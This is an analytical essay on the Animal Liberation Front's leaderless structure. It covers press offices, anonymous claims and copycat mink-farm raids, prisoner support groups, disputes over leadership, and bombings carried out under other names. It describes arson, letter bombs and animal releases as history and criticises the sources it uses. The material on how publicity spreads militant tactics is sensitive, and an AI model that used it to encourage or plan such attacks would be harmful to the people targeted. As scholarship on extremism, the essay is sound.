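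Real networks also change with the work they are doing. DAIS's *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* studied the groups behind 11 attacks and found that members became more connected as the attack approached and much less connected afterwards, when police had disrupted them. An ambitious plan can therefore create the links that separate cells are supposed to avoid.

### What separate cells give up

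The most obvious drawback is that planning becomes harder. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that groups without central direction tend to duplicate some tasks and neglect others, and that each part may act without weighing the risk to the rest. Two ALF cells could pick the same farm in the same week, and the second would find the police waiting. Nobody could ask ten cells to strike ten suppliers of one laboratory on the same night without being in touch with all of them.

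Cells also find it hard to share skills. If one cell learns from a mistake, the others may never hear of it, and a cell that needs a vet or a driver has no list of members to consult. Published accounts can pass on some knowledge, but readers can't easily ask the writer questions or check whether he knew the subject.

Weak screening is a more surprising drawback, because people usually praise decentralized groups for their security. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe Italian militants of the 1970s whose local leaders could recruit whole groups of supporters without waiting for background checks. They also compare West German militants of the same decade. The left-wing groups were more hierarchical and met regularly, and their members rarely betrayed one another under interrogation. The right-wing groups were scattered and decentralized. Police routinely infiltrated them, and prisoners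 often gave up their associates.

This doesn't refute Garfinkel, because the right-wing militants evidently knew people they could betray. But it does show that the damage from an arrest depends on how likely the captured person is to talk, as well as on the number of links. Gutfraind treated that likelihood as the same for every network. People who have lived and worked together for years may be more loyal than people who barely know each other, so a structure with fewer links could still lose more people through each one.

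Separate cells can also ruin one another's negotiations. In October 1970 one cell of the Quebec Liberation Front, a loose network of separatists, kidnapped a British diplomat. Another cell, apparently not well informed about the plan, kidnapped the Quebec labour minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell announced that the Front would free both men if the authorities met two of its demands. The second insisted on all of them, and Laporte was killed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones stress that the two cells had been friendly and blame poor communication between them.

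A movement with leaders can offer a truce. The Women's Social and Political Union, the largest militant suffragette organization, called truces in 1910 and 1911 in response to bills that would have given some women the vote, and the number of court cases fell. Nobody could offer a truce on behalf of the ALF, even to a laboratory that agreed to stop using dogs in return.

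## Press offices and anonymous claims

ALF cells may have no contact with one another, but activists elsewhere can read public accounts of what a cell has done. The cell sends a communiqué to a press office or website, which publishes it. Journalists then report it, and strangers may get ideas from it.

### From one mink farm to another

One night in August 2023, someone cut through the fence of a Wisconsin fur farm and opened the cages of about 3,000 of its 4,000 mink. The North American Animal Liberation Press Office received an anonymous message about the raid, and the Minneapolis Star Tribune quoted the message. The senders hoped that many of the mink would "enjoy their freedom in the wild".

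A month later somebody released thousands more mink from a farm in Pennsylvania. The North American Animal Liberation Press Office published that claim of responsibility too, in *Stahl Fur Farm in Sunbury, Pennsylvania, Raided, Thousands of Mink Liberated* (2023). The sender, who wrote as one person, said "a recent communique" on the office's website had inspired the raid.

The sender didn't name the communiqué, though the Wisconsin one was only a few weeks old. One line in an anonymous message is weak evidence of the sender's motives, and the sender may have planned to raid a fur farm anyway. Still, it is a first-hand account of how someone can take up an idea from a published claim without being recruited. The sender also enclosed photographs and video, which the press office offered to journalists.

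### News coverage in place of orders

Commanders tell fighters what to attack, and fighters report what happened. Published claims can convey some of the same information without anyone giving an order. Anyone who read about the Wisconsin raid learned that other activists considered a fur farm a suitable target, that they had chosen to open the cages, and that police had arrested nobody.

Garfinkel describes a feedback loop that runs through the news media. Journalists report some actions widely and ignore others. Sympathizers copy the ones that seem to have worked, and the most spectacular successes bring in people who have never acted before. People soon forget the failures. A single action can also suggest a new kind of target. When one ELF activist attacks an SUV dealership, for example, others get the idea of attacking dealerships.

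He thinks a leaderless cause needs a steady supply of new actions to survive. Supporters lose interest if nothing seems to be happening, and reading about other people's raids lets them imagine taking part before they are ready to act. His clearest example is a series of attacks on Long Island, New York, in late 2000, including several fires at new houses. The arsonists seem to have been teenagers who had read press accounts of earlier actions and visited the ELF's website.

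News coverage is in some ways a poor substitute for orders, because journalists choose stories for their own reasons. Thousands of loose mink make a better story than glued locks at a butcher's shop, so activists who copy what they see in the news may come to favour mink farms, whether or not that does the most for animals. If failed raids seldom make the news, readers may also think raids are easier than they are.

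Readers also hear from the farmers. Challis Hobbs of Fur Commission USA, the mink farmers' trade body, said the Wisconsin farm had recovered about 90% of the released mink. After a release in Iowa in October 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that searchers had found just over 60% by the end of the week and that time was running out for the rest. The trade body has an interest in making the raids look futile and cruel, but a sympathizer who believed its figures could reasonably decide to do something other than raid farms.

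A press office makes the loop work better, but activists can publicize their claims without one. In July 1997, people who had released mink in Washington State faxed their claim to news media, according to The Seattle Times' *Cle Elum Mink Farm Raided* (1997). Garfinkel points out that if the ELF's website disappeared, activists could still write to journalists or post anonymously in public forums. The Independent Media Center, a radical news organization, published the full text of one ELF claim in 2003.

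A press office does keep claims permanently available, including those too old to be news. In June 2019, the North American Animal Liberation Press Office published *600 Mink Liberated from Jerry Marr Mink Farm in Washington State*, an account of a raid from the previous November. Few newspapers would have wanted the story by then, but anyone could still find it on the office's website.

### Webb's policy

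In the 1980s the ALF's British Supporters Group also dealt with journalists. Its organizers stopped speaking for the ALF because of constant police attention. In October 1991 activists set up a separate press office under Robin Webb to receive anonymous claims without exposing the Supporters Group to conspiracy charges. Webb told *No Compromise* that they chose him because he had a respectable image.

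Webb also told the magazine that his policy was "never to criticize any action, whatever it may be", as long as the people who did it sincerely meant to further animal liberation. This suited a leaderless movement because if he had praised some raids and condemned others, he would have started to look like a leader, and activists whose methods he disliked might have stopped sending him their claims.

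The policy committed him to defending actions that the ALF's own guidelines ruled out. It also depended on whether the writer of an anonymous note was sincere, which he couldn't know.

Webb could still tell journalists that an action fell outside ALF policy, and so was not the ALF's, without condemning it. But a newspaper reader would probably not notice the difference between "this was not the ALF" and "this was wrong", and might well have expected a condemnation.

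After Parliament passed the Terrorism Act 2000, the office dropped the ALF from its name and became the Animal Liberation Press Office. The change was partly meant to avoid police attention. The new name was also more accurate, because Webb passed on claims that activists made under names other than the ALF's. In 2006, a High Court judge still held that the office was a vital part of the ALF's strategy.

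### The North American office

Activists founded the North American office in 1994, and Steven Best, a philosophy professor at the University of Texas at El Paso, reopened it in December 2004. Its officers have included Jerry Vlasak, the doctor whom the masked man disowned on CBS. The officers argue that if they knew who sent them claims, the police would quickly have imprisoned them. That is reasonable, but the lack of charges might also mean that prosecutors couldn't prove a connection.

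The office also makes its own case for raids, and it has done so before hearing from the raiders. In October 2024 it publicized another Pennsylvania raid in *Hundreds of Captive Mink Liberated From Pennsylvania's Only Remaining Fur Farm* (North American Animal Liberation Press Office, 2024), although no communiqué had arrived. It defended the raid by reusing a paragraph about caged mink from the year before, including the sentence about the animals "liberated this weekend".

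The office was still active in the autumn of 2026. On 18 October the North American Animal Liberation Press Office (2026) announced that someone had released 1,500 mink in Idaho. Two days later it posted the farmer's complaint that many of the animals had died from the heat or been killed by cars, adding "(LOL)" to the heading. The next day it attacked the fur industry's explanations of such raids. So the office's staff follow the coverage of their announcements and respond to it.

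They also credit raids with results the raids may not have caused. Later that month the office reported that a mink farm in Iowa had closed, and recalled that ALF activists had released 3,000 mink there in 1998, 28 years earlier. American fur farming has shrunk greatly since the 1990s, as the office often points out, so the farm might have closed without the raid. The office's figures for the decline are also imprecise. It put the number of remaining American fur farms at fewer than 50 in 2023 and fewer than 100 in 2026.

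### Bite Back's totals

Nicolas Atwood, an activist in Florida, started the website and magazine *Bite Back* in 2001 and registered the site in Malaysia. Its name probably comes from an arson campaign against the American fur trade in the 1990s. Activists could leave claims of responsibility on the site, which kept a running diary of actions from around the world.

For 2004, *Bite Back* counted 17,262 animals removed and 554 acts of sabotage, vandalism and arson worldwide. These figures are the movement's own claims, most of which nobody could check. They could be too high or too low, since some activists exaggerate and others never report what they did.

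The total for animals is particularly hard to interpret. A raid the size of the Wisconsin one would account for more than a sixth of it, so two or three large releases could make an ordinary year look remarkable. A count of this kind also includes any animals that left their cages but did not stay free.

The number of attacks comes to about one and a half a day worldwide. In the 1990s, Webb estimated at least 15 to 20 actions a night in Britain alone, or more than 5,000 a year. The gap is large enough to suggest that he was also guessing high, though activity could have fallen a great deal in between, or most small actions may have gone unreported, as he said they did.

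Journalists sometimes misunderstood what *Bite Back* was. Its web address included the words "direct action", and a 2013 Associated Press article, *Activist Group Claim they Released Mink from Idaho Farm*, said a group called "Direct Action" had claimed the release on its website. By early 2021 the magazine appeared irregularly and no longer took new subscriptions.

Other outlets have continued. In October 2026, the North American press office published a translated claim from Argentina in which seven activists described taking 16 hens. It opened an account on the newsletter service Substack the same month. Its officers also planned a stall at a vegan festival in North Carolina, with free pamphlets and merchandise.

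Unoffensive Animal (2024), an anonymous website, had been publishing activists' reports for almost a decade and was inviting more in November 2024. Its editors described the reports as a way for activists to talk to comrades they don't know and to inspire others to act. They don't want to know who the senders are or what they plan to do next. But they won't publish racist or sexist messages, and they leave out open rescues, in which activists take animals without hiding their identity. An activist whose report they reject can still call the action ALF, but must find another way to publicize it.

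### What a press officer can know

A press officer can usually find out whether something happened, because a fire or a broken fence leaves traces that police and reporters can see, but it is harder to check whether the claim's sender described it correctly. In 2010 the North American office published a claim that activists had firebombed a mink farm in Oregon. There had been a fire, which reportedly damaged a building, a boat and several vehicles. But the sheriff told the Associated Press that the residents had already got rid of their mink after earlier attacks.

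The ELF's press office made worse mistakes. Joosse recounts how a *New York Times* reporter checked its bulletins about Long Island. According to one bulletin, activists had burned 16 nearly finished luxury homes and done $3.5 million in damage. The fire had in fact gutted one unit in a condominium complex and done around $200,000 in damage.

Photographs and video help verify a claim, since whoever took them must have been there. But they don't show that the sender took them, or that everyone involved agrees with the message. The ELF's spokesman Craig Rosebraugh admitted he had "no way to know" whether the claims he received really came from the ELF. Garfinkel adds that activists could claim a fire they had nothing to do with because it suited their cause.

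He also points out that the ELF's record of never having injured anyone depends on which actions people claim. They claim an action only after it has happened, and if an arsonist killed somebody by accident, presumably nobody would claim the fire. The same applies to the ALF, so a list of claimed actions will make the activists look more careful than they are, even if every claim on it is true.

Confusion can arise even without a communiqué. On 12 August 2026, intruders cut a fence at an Oregon farm and about 1,500 mink escaped. Born Free USA's *1,500 Mink Escape in Oregon* summarizes local reporting that the ALF appeared to have taken responsibility. But Vegan FTA's *1,500 Minks Escaped from Oregon Fur Farm After Fence Was Cut* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that a press release from about a week after the raid stated that no claim had arrived.

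The most likely explanation is that reporters mistook the press office for the ALF itself. Vegan FTA made the same mistake when it wrote that the ALF had not heard "from any of its members". The press office explains that it is separate whenever it can, but journalists want to name a group, and a press office with "Animal Liberation" in its title looks like one.

A press officer also cannot tell whether the people who acted accept what he tells the public about them. They could object only by sending another anonymous message, and he could not know whether it came from the same people. The masked man's complaint about Vlasak had the same problem.

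### Publicity and persuasion

Garfinkel and Joosse, both writing about the ELF, reached different conclusions about how much spokesmen help. ELF supporters began sending communiqués to Rosebraugh and his colleague Leslie James Pickering in 1997. The two men gave interviews from their homes at first, and later opened a press office and published a magazine.

Garfinkel attributes most of the ELF's success to its press officers, who he says "dramatically" increased the attention its actions received. He cites friendly coverage and appearances on National Public Radio and before Congress. The congressional appearance is less impressive than it sounds, because Congress had subpoenaed Rosebraugh, as Garfinkel reports later in the paper.

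In *Elves, Environmentalism, and 'Eco-Terror'* (2012), Joosse tested how successful the spokesmen had been. He studied *The New York Times* because other newspapers follow its lead and because Rosebraugh and Pickering had tried especially hard to get into the New York media. He excluded passing mentions and short news summaries, which left 62 articles from October 1998 to November 2009. He coded these by hand, noting themes as he read and refining them by comparing articles, and then counted certain keywords as a check.

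The newspaper cited Rosebraugh more than any other person, about as often as it cited FBI representatives and far more often than anyone from the businesses under attack. On publicity alone, Garfinkel was right. But the spokespeople spent much of their coverage explaining their own role.

| ELF spokesperson | Appearances | With an explanation of the leaderless structure | With some of the ELF's political ideas |
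|---|---|---|---|
| Craig Rosebraugh | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Elaine D. Close | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Leslie James Pickering | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Joosse thinks this follows from their odd position. Journalists prefer sources who hold a recognized post in an organization. Rosebraugh told them he was not a member of the ELF and knew almost nothing about it, so they kept asking why they should listen to him.

ELF activists worked at night and stayed out of sight, so other people could decide what their actions meant. Earth First! protesters had sat in trees and buried themselves in logging roads, and anyone who saw a picture could tell what they were risking and why. Some ALF raiders have been proud of staying hidden. Vara-Orta (2008), on a *Los Angeles Times* blog, quoted a communiqué that read, "Our wisdom will appear to you long before we will."

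The articles often made the ELF look both silly and frightening, a combination Joosse calls the "dangerous clown". One reporter described Rosebraugh as a "lanky vegan" while presenting him as the spokesman of an ecoterrorist group. In 24 of the 62 articles, the FBI directly called the ELF terrorist. Environmentalists who worked within the law mostly wanted nothing to do with the group. Joosse concludes that the leaderless structure was partly why the spokesmen failed to get their ideas across.

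The evidence for that last step is weaker than the evidence for the bad press. Joosse had no similar group of arsonists with open leaders to compare with the ELF, and such a group might have fared just as badly, especially after 11 September 2001. One of his best examples of the "dangerous clown" is a magazine profile called "From Tree-Hugger to Terrorist", about Craig Marshall, an activist whom readers could see and name. That visibility didn't help the ELF's image there, though Marshall was already a convict by then.

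His keyword counts are also more mixed than his conclusion. Words for terrorism appeared in 26% of the headlines, against 15% for words such as "activist" and "environmentalist". But among the 45 articles that the newspaper had indexed by subject, 58% had activist terms and 38% had terrorist ones. Olson, in *The Rhetoric of Eco-Revolutionary Activism*, agrees that the language of terror had become dominant by early 2006, but gives more weight to public fears after the Oklahoma City bombing and 11 September, and to flaws in the ELF's rhetoric.

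Much of the disagreement comes from considering different audiences. Joosse measured whether the ELF's ideas reached the public in a respectable form, and mostly they didn't. But a potential arsonist needs only the news that somebody has burned down a building and a rough idea of why, which even a hostile article can provide. Rosebraugh also wanted to reach the owners of other businesses, who might change their plans if they thought they were next. A story that called him a terrorist would, if anything, have frightened them more. Joosse studied only the articles, so his results don't show whether the coverage inspired any readers.

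Coverage of the ALF can have the same imbalance. When the Utah broadcaster KSL reported the Idaho raid in October 2026, in *Intruders break into mink farm, release about 1,500 animals*, it gave the claim of responsibility part of one sentence and did not name the group. Most of the rest came from the farmer, who described mink dying of thirst and a hundred neighbours helping to catch the survivors. But anyone considering a similar raid could also read that the intruders had opened six of the eight rows of pens and that police had made no arrests.

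## Support groups, money and organizers

Police catch some raiders, who then need lawyers, money and visitors. Other cells could hardly provide these without drawing attention to themselves. In Britain, the ALF Supporters Group, which operated openly, began providing this support in 1982.

### The Supporters Group

Dave Nicholls wanted the Group to raise money for people under arrest and to win the ALF more support within the animal rights movement, according to The Talon Conspiracy's *The ALF Supporters Group Newsletter* (2013). The Group reached its long-term membership goal within two weeks. Anyone could join by paying a subscription, and the organizers raised more money from donations, events and merchandise.

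The newsletter carried reports of actions and the names and addresses of prisoners. The Group put out 19 issues between 1982 and 1986, and police seized so many copies that The Talon Conspiracy's archivists had trouble finding a complete set. The archivists admire much of the newsletter, but think the writing came to "border on the cultish".

Robin Lane, who became press officer in August 1986 and later ran the Group's office, described the work to the Undercover Policing Inquiry, a judge-led investigation into police spying on political groups. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI* (2024), a summary of his evidence by campaigners against such spying, makes the Group sound like a small charity. Three or four people ran it. A treasurer in Dorset handled the money, others produced the magazine, and Lane did the office work, which was close to a full-time job. His mother was a member,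 and as far as he knew she had nothing to do with ALF actions.

Lane said the money paid for printing, office costs and help for people who had been arrested or imprisoned. He denied that any of it paid for actions. He had a reason to deny it, since he had gone to prison for incitement, but most ALF actions cost very little, and police could easily have traced payments from the Group's bank account.

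A public body also has to worry about the law in ways a cell doesn't. Late in 1986 the Group's solicitor advised against publishing one article because a court might consider it incitement. The organizers had already printed the magazine, so they tore out the article's pages.

The Supporters Group therefore had leaders, and police could raid its office whenever they had grounds. But it didn't need to know who belonged to the cells. The people it helped were in custody or facing trial, so the police already knew about them.

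### Help in prison

Lee told Wicklund that prisoners were allowed two visits a month and that getting letters was in many ways the high point of his day. During his first sentence, in the 1970s, he had gone on hunger strike to get vegan meals and clothing. Support Animal Rights Prisoners, another British group, later campaigned for vegan food and toiletries in prisons, and since 1994 the Vegan Prisoners Support Group has worked with the prison authorities to supply them.

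This support makes prison easier to bear, though it doesn't make arrest less likely. People considering a raid on a laboratory can know beforehand that strangers will write to them and help with legal costs. Nobody has measured how many people act because of that, and it may be very few. Support may do more to keep prisoners in the movement. While serving his ten-year sentence, Lee helped Vivien Smith, a former colleague from the press office, start the magazine *Arkangel*, and learned several languages so he could work with activists abroad after his release.

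Prisoners also get recognition that anonymous raiders do not. The Supporters Group treats them as prisoners of conscience, and some people who would never support a raid sympathize with them. Albert Beale, a lifelong pacifist who had criticisms of the ALF, told the inquiry that he felt a "basic solidarity" with people facing prison for following their conscience, even if he would not have done what they did.

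Support groups still have to decide which prisoners to help. Andy Coles, a police officer who had spied on animal rights groups, claimed that activists set up Support Animal Rights Prisoners for violent offenders who would not qualify for the Supporters Group's help. Lane called this "nonsense". Either way, a group that publishes a list of ALF prisoners comes closer than anyone else in the movement to saying who belongs to the ALF.

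### Homes for the animals

The good homes that the guidelines require can be expensive to run. In 1985 Lane and three friends formed a small group called RATS to raise money for animal sanctuaries, some of which looked after animals from laboratories. The Supporters Group lent them the money to print their first leaflet, and RATS later raised funds for the Group in return.

Lee thought that people who didn't campaign should take in the rescued animals. This saves campaigners time. It also keeps them safer, because a rescued animal can link its new owner to a crime. Lane had a beagle from a laboratory. When police arrested him and his girlfriend over damage to a researcher's house, he told Wicklund, they said they knew the dog was stolen and threatened to take it away unless the couple answered questions. The couple refused, and Lane admitted where the dog had come from only after its death.

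### The quarrel with the BUAV

For a time, the much richer British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV) gave the ALF Supporters Group part of its London offices rent-free and praised ALF actions in its newspaper, *The Liberator*. In 1982 several ALF activists, including Roger Yates and Dave McColl, joined the BUAV's executive committee and used their positions to make the organization more radical.

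Kim Stallwood, who worked for the BUAV at the time, described what followed in an essay for Best and Nocella's 2004 anthology. He wrote that the new committee members considered all political action a waste of time and wanted to spend the society's resources only on direct action. He believed that by the mid-1980s the ALF had lost its ethical foundation and become an opportunity "for misfits and misanthropes to seek personal revenge". In 1984 the board reluctantly voted to expel the Supporters Group from the building and withdraw its political support. Stallwood thought the ALF became increasingly isolated afterwards.

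He had been more positive when interviewed for *'They Clearly Now See the Link'*, published in 1985. He called the BUAV militant and said its membership had grown from 4,000 to 16,000 since 1978. He also said it supported direct action "morally but not in a physical or financial way", which is hard to reconcile with the free office space, or with the defence funds for arrested activists that he mentioned in the same interview. But he was already arguing for work with trade unions and political parties, so his later complaint about the committee is at least consistent with what he wanted then.

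The Supporters Group replied that the BUAV's people were do-nothing liberals, according to the notes on the newspaper in The Talon Conspiracy's *BUAV Liberator (1983. London, England)*. ALF supporters had also criticized the BUAV's political campaigns and its spending on wages, and some of them thought the BUAV resented this criticism as much as it disliked arson. The archivists call the split a "bitter divorce" but don't put all the blame on the BUAV. They point out that direct action became harder to defend once activists using other names began sending letter bombs.

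The break may also have been less complete than Stallwood remembered. Two years after the expulsion, the newspaper was still reporting on closed laboratories and freed animals, according to The Talon Conspiracy's *BUAV Liberator (1986. London, England)*.

Activists could gain influence over the BUAV by joining its committee, and the BUAV could evict them because it controlled the building. The ALF itself had no committee to join and no building to be evicted from. The Supporters Group lost its office in the eviction and by 1986 was working from another in Hammersmith, but a cell that had never used the building lost nothing it needed for a raid.

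### Did the ALF have leaders?

The public side clearly had people in charge. It is harder to settle whether anyone was in charge of the raids, partly because people use the word "leader" for different kinds of influence. An activist can inspire others by giving them reasons to act, even without meeting them. He can coordinate them by putting them in touch, training them or helping them agree on a date, though they remain free to refuse. Or he can command them, telling particular people what to do and expecting them to obey.

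Garfinkel's definition of leaderless resistance allows for inspiration but not command, and probably not for coordination by a central organizer either.

In the 1970s Lee was a leader in the everyday sense, since by his own account the attacks on hunt vehicles were his idea. The ALF's first members could plan together, so there was some coordination. But there is no sign that Lee could give orders, and the quarrel over arson suggests that the activists settled policy by arguing.

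Coordination seems to have continued into the early 1980s, when the ALF was spreading beyond its original members. In January 1981 activists attacked the homes and cars of 40 animal researchers across Britain in a single campaign. Separate cells could not have arranged that without some contact, though it is unclear who did so or how.

Lee spoke for the ALF in those years and sometimes sounded like its leader. He told Windeatt that "we've got between 500 to 1,000 active members" and explained "our policy" on threatening people. But in the same answer he said that the groups met informally in small cells and that he didn't always hear about those abroad. His wide estimate of the membership also suggests that he didn't command it, since a commander would probably have known the number more precisely.

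### The story of Valerie

The most detailed claim that Lee did more than talk comes from Ingrid Newkirk, president of the American animal rights organization People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). In *Free the Animals*, she writes that an American police officer, whom she calls Valerie, flew to London in the early 1980s to find Lee. Valerie pretended to be a reporter, and Stallwood introduced them in a pub near the BUAV's offices. Lee arranged for her to attend a training course for ALF activists in the north of England, where the participants used code names and only Lee knew who everyone was. Valerie then went home, formed a cell and took 24 cats from Howard University in Washington on Christmas Eve 1982.

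If this is true, Lee was coordinating, and he put everyone on the course at risk because the police could have learned all their names from one man. It still would not show that he commanded anyone. In the book, he gives Valerie no target, and when they part he refuses to shake her hand, telling her, "What you do is our handshake."

But the story is doubtful. Newkirk acknowledges that she fictionalized it, and Jo Shoesmith, an American lawyer and animal rights activist, says that Valerie is entirely fictitious. Some details also fit badly with other evidence. Newkirk presents Valerie's cell as the first in the United States, although people calling themselves the American ALF had raided New York University in 1979. In the book, Stallwood explains that Lee has the use of an office because he has just left prison, but Lee told Wicklund that he got out in April 1978 and mentioned no other sentence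 before his arrest in 1986. Newkirk could have got such details wrong while disguising a real person, but the book is still too weak as evidence to prove that the training course took place.

Lee answered that he had encouraged people but had not organized them. "It is very autonomous," he told Wicklund. The prosecutors who called him the General also named two area commanders, a lieutenant and some foot soldiers. *The early history of animal rights extremism*, from Understanding Animal Research, a British organization that defends animal experiments, says he went to prison for "his part in a firebombing campaign", which could mean almost anything from lighting fires to writing articles. Since nearly all the evidence against him came from his writing, the case is much better evidence that he inspired people than that he commanded them. Somebody probably coordinated at least some of the actions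 in the early 1980s, most likely Lee, but the only detailed account of him doing it is Newkirk's.

### After Lee's arrest

Lane took over as press officer within months of Lee's arrest. He told the inquiry that activists contacted the office anonymously and that he heard about actions only afterwards. "It would have been ridiculous for me to have known," he said, because the Supporters Group could not risk a conspiracy charge.

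Bob Lambert, an undercover officer who spied on London activists in the 1980s, claimed to have monitored a "hierarchy" at "the ALF office". Lane replied that there was no hierarchy and that he had never seen Lambert at the office. Each man had reasons to favor his own account. Lane had spent decades denying that he organized crimes, and Lambert had won a police commendation for undercover work that would have looked less impressive without a hierarchy to watch. Beale told the inquiry that a police spy has to make a group look "more furtive and more wicked" to justify spying on it.

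The pattern of raids is better evidence than either man's word. Lee recalled that raids fell off when the courts jailed him and other activists, then picked up again. Lane went to prison in June 1988, and for about three years the ALF had no regular press officer, though the former prisoner John Curtin gave some interviews. During that gap, in March 1990, activists took 82 beagle puppies and 26 rabbits from Interfauna, a supplier of laboratory animals. Someone must have organized that raid, but the raiders evidently did not need a well-known spokesman to tell them to do it.

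### The ruling on Webb

Webb became press officer in 1991. Oxford University was later building an animal laboratory and obtained an injunction restricting protests around it. In 2006, the university went to court to extend the injunction to Webb, both as an individual and as the representative of everyone who acted in the ALF's name.

That brought the ALF's claim that it is not an organization before a judge. According to an activist's report of the case, *ALF Press Officer Injuncted in High Court* (z, 2006), Webb's lawyers argued that the ALF was not an association in law and that no one, including Webb, could represent such a disparate collection of people. They added that he had not been to Oxfordshire for at least six years. Lee and Keith Mann, a former ALF prisoner, gave written statements in his support.

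Mr Justice Irwin was not convinced. In *Oxford University v Webb*, decided on 13 October 2006, he called Webb a "central and pivotal figure" in the ALF and ruled that the injunction should cover him. Rizwan Majid, who represented the university, said afterwards that Webb had claimed to be the "press officer for an organisation that does not exist". The criticism is fair, because Webb's role as press officer did make the ALF look like an organization, and he had little reason to object when a court took that appearance seriously.

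Irwin called Webb "pivotal" because of his publicity work, not because he gave orders. BBC News' *Oxford wins court ruling over ALF* reports that the judge accepted it was unlikely that Webb had taken any practical part in ALF crime for many years. But he thought Webb worked to increase the fear that crimes caused, and that without such encouragement fewer people would join the movement and many would leave it.

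Even that finding may overstate how much the ALF depended on its press officer, given what activists did without one between 1988 and 1991. Disputed evidence also suggests that Webb went beyond publicity. In 1998 Channel 4 broadcast secret footage in which he appeared to advise an undercover journalist on making a bomb. Webb said the programme had quoted him out of context, which Channel 4 denied. If the footage was fair, he was willing to help a man who had come to him with a plan. That is more serious than explaining raids to reporters, but it doesn't mean he was directing the man.

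Irwin could use the injunction to order Webb to keep away from the laboratory, but, as Webb's lawyers had said, Webb had no list of activists to pass the order on to.

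## Violence, other names and disowned acts

Webb could not have passed on an order to avoid violence either, and nobody could have expelled an activist who ignored one. Under the guidelines, someone who sets out to injure a person is not acting as the ALF. This rule determines whether an attack counts as an ALF action, but it does not prevent the attack. From 1982 onwards, activists who wanted to injure people mostly used other names.

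### The Animal Rights Militia and the Justice Department

In November 1982, people calling themselves the Animal Rights Militia sent letter bombs to the leaders of Britain's main political parties, including the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Roberts's *Against All Odds* says the Militia sent letter bombs early in 1983 to targets that included several animal researchers, so either there were two batches or Roberts got the date wrong. None of the bombs Roberts describes exploded, and other activists severely criticized the senders.

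The Militia's name reappeared in the winter of 1985–86, when people using it claimed responsibility for six small bomb attacks on scientists and car bombs aimed at four researchers. In April 1986 they announced they would give no more warnings.

The Justice Department name appeared in 1993. According to Busher and colleagues, people using it claimed 31 attacks that year and about 100 in 1994, many of them with devices sent by post. In June 1994 a letter bomb exploded in the hands of a secretary at Stena Sealink, a ferry company that carried live animals for export, and caused minor injuries. Unusually for the movement, the people claiming the attacks said openly that they wanted to hurt people.

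Neither name necessarily belonged to a single group. Busher and colleagues attribute the Militia's 1994 fires, which did about £3 million of damage on the Isle of Wight, to Barry Horne, who worked largely alone. A court imprisoned Gurjeet Aujla for the Stena Sealink bombs, but the judge did not hold him responsible for the Justice Department's other attacks. Somebody else was probably using the Justice Department name too, so it seems to have been about as open for others to use as the ALF's.

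### The "RL" article

In October 1984 the ALF Supporters Group's newsletter carried an article signed "RL", presumably Ronnie Lee. RL thought the ALF should keep its policy against violence for tactical reasons, but saw nothing to stop activists from forming "fresh groups" under "new names whose policies do not preclude the use of violence" towards people who abused animals.

The passage more likely dates from October 1984, when the Militia was already two years old, than from 1981. Busher and colleagues, who take it from Henshaw's book, give the earlier date, which would mean it came before the Militia and may have inspired it. But the Supporters Group did not exist until 1982, and they themselves place Lee's attack on "half-baked pacifist ideology" in the newsletter's October 1984 issue.

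Lee had thought differently in 1974, when he wrote that activists should let "a reverence for life and a hatred of violence" set the limits of direct action. By 1989 he was suggesting that attacks with high explosives went too far. The 1984 article falls between these positions. It could restrain violence by defending the ALF's limit, but it could also encourage violence by showing would-be bombers how to avoid being accused of breaking the ALF's rules.

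### Did the separate names matter?

Paul Wilkinson, a scholar of terrorism, argued that the ALF, the Militia and the Justice Department were essentially the same. The political scientist Robert Garner thought it pointless to argue otherwise about a leaderless movement. Webb accepted that the same people might be involved in all three. He told *No Compromise* that if someone wanted to act as the Militia or the Justice Department, the ALF's policy of taking precautions not to endanger life "no longer applies".

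Horne is a likely example of the overlap. In 1988 he led an attempt to free a captive dolphin, which writers on the movement usually describe as an ALF action. Journalists didn't keep the names apart either. A 1994 editorial in The Independent, *In peril from eco-terrorism*, called the Justice Department an ALF "offshoot".

Defenders of the ALF answer that the separate names preserved a real limit on violence. Keith Mann wrote in his memoir that he joined the ALF because he strongly objected to violence, by which he meant violence against living beings, not damage to objects. Someone like him could keep using the ALF's name without endorsing letter bombs.

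Both sides could be right. If the same man glues locks as the ALF and posts a letter bomb as the Justice Department, Wilkinson is right about who the activists are, but there is still a limit on what they do in the ALF's name. That limit helps victims only if having to adopt another name deters some would-be attackers.

Disowning violence may have deterred a few activists, because acting under another name would have lost them the ALF's reputation and perhaps the Supporters Group's help. Busher and colleagues point out that physical attacks on people remained scarce for decades after the "RL" article, which suggests to them that disowning violence did more than lead activists to commit it under another name. Fear of prison or reluctance to hurt anyone could also explain the scarcity.

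### False claims and convenient denials

Opponents and hoaxers can also use an open name. In November 1984 a caller told the *Sunday Mirror* that the ALF had injected Mars bars with rat poison. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, the newspaper's deputy news editor told the police, the police commissioner told the Home Office minister David Mellor, and Mellor told the House of Commons that the call had come from the ALF. This attribution depended on a stranger's phone call, although a letter and a Mars bar followed.

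In that case Mellor was probably right about who had called. ALF activists later admitted that the poisoning was a hoax, and Roberts counts it among their actions. But an opponent of the ALF could have made the same call and sent the same letter.

One opponent did try something similar. In June 1990 an unknown "British Animal Rights Society" claimed to have attached a nail bomb to a huntsman's Land Rover in Somerset. Forensic evidence led the police to the vehicle's owner. According to Mann, he admitted bombing it himself to discredit the animal rights movement, and asked the court to take two similar offences into account. He went to prison for nine months. He invented a new name instead of using the ALF's, but he evidently expected the public to blame the whole movement.

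His hoax came a few days after two much more serious attacks, which nobody has explained. Bombs exploded under the cars of a veterinary surgeon at the Porton Down defence laboratory and a scientist at Bristol University, and shrapnel from the second injured a baby in a passing pushchair. Nobody claimed either bomb. An equally unknown "Animal Abused Society" had claimed an explosion at Bristol University the year before. Some activists thought their enemies had planted these bombs too. Mann found it implausible that people who had always used simple home-made devices would switch to sophisticated explosives and then never be heard from again.

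The huntsman's case shows that such deceptions happen, but it is weak evidence about the other bombs. Real activists might also have stopped after badly injuring a baby. The police never caught the bombers, so it is still not known whether they were activists.

Activists can also use the rule to deny responsibility. If somebody dies in an ALF arson, other activists can say that the arsonists failed to take proper care and so were never ALF. They may sincerely believe it. But if activists disown every harmful act this way, the ALF's clean record will partly result from how they define the ALF.

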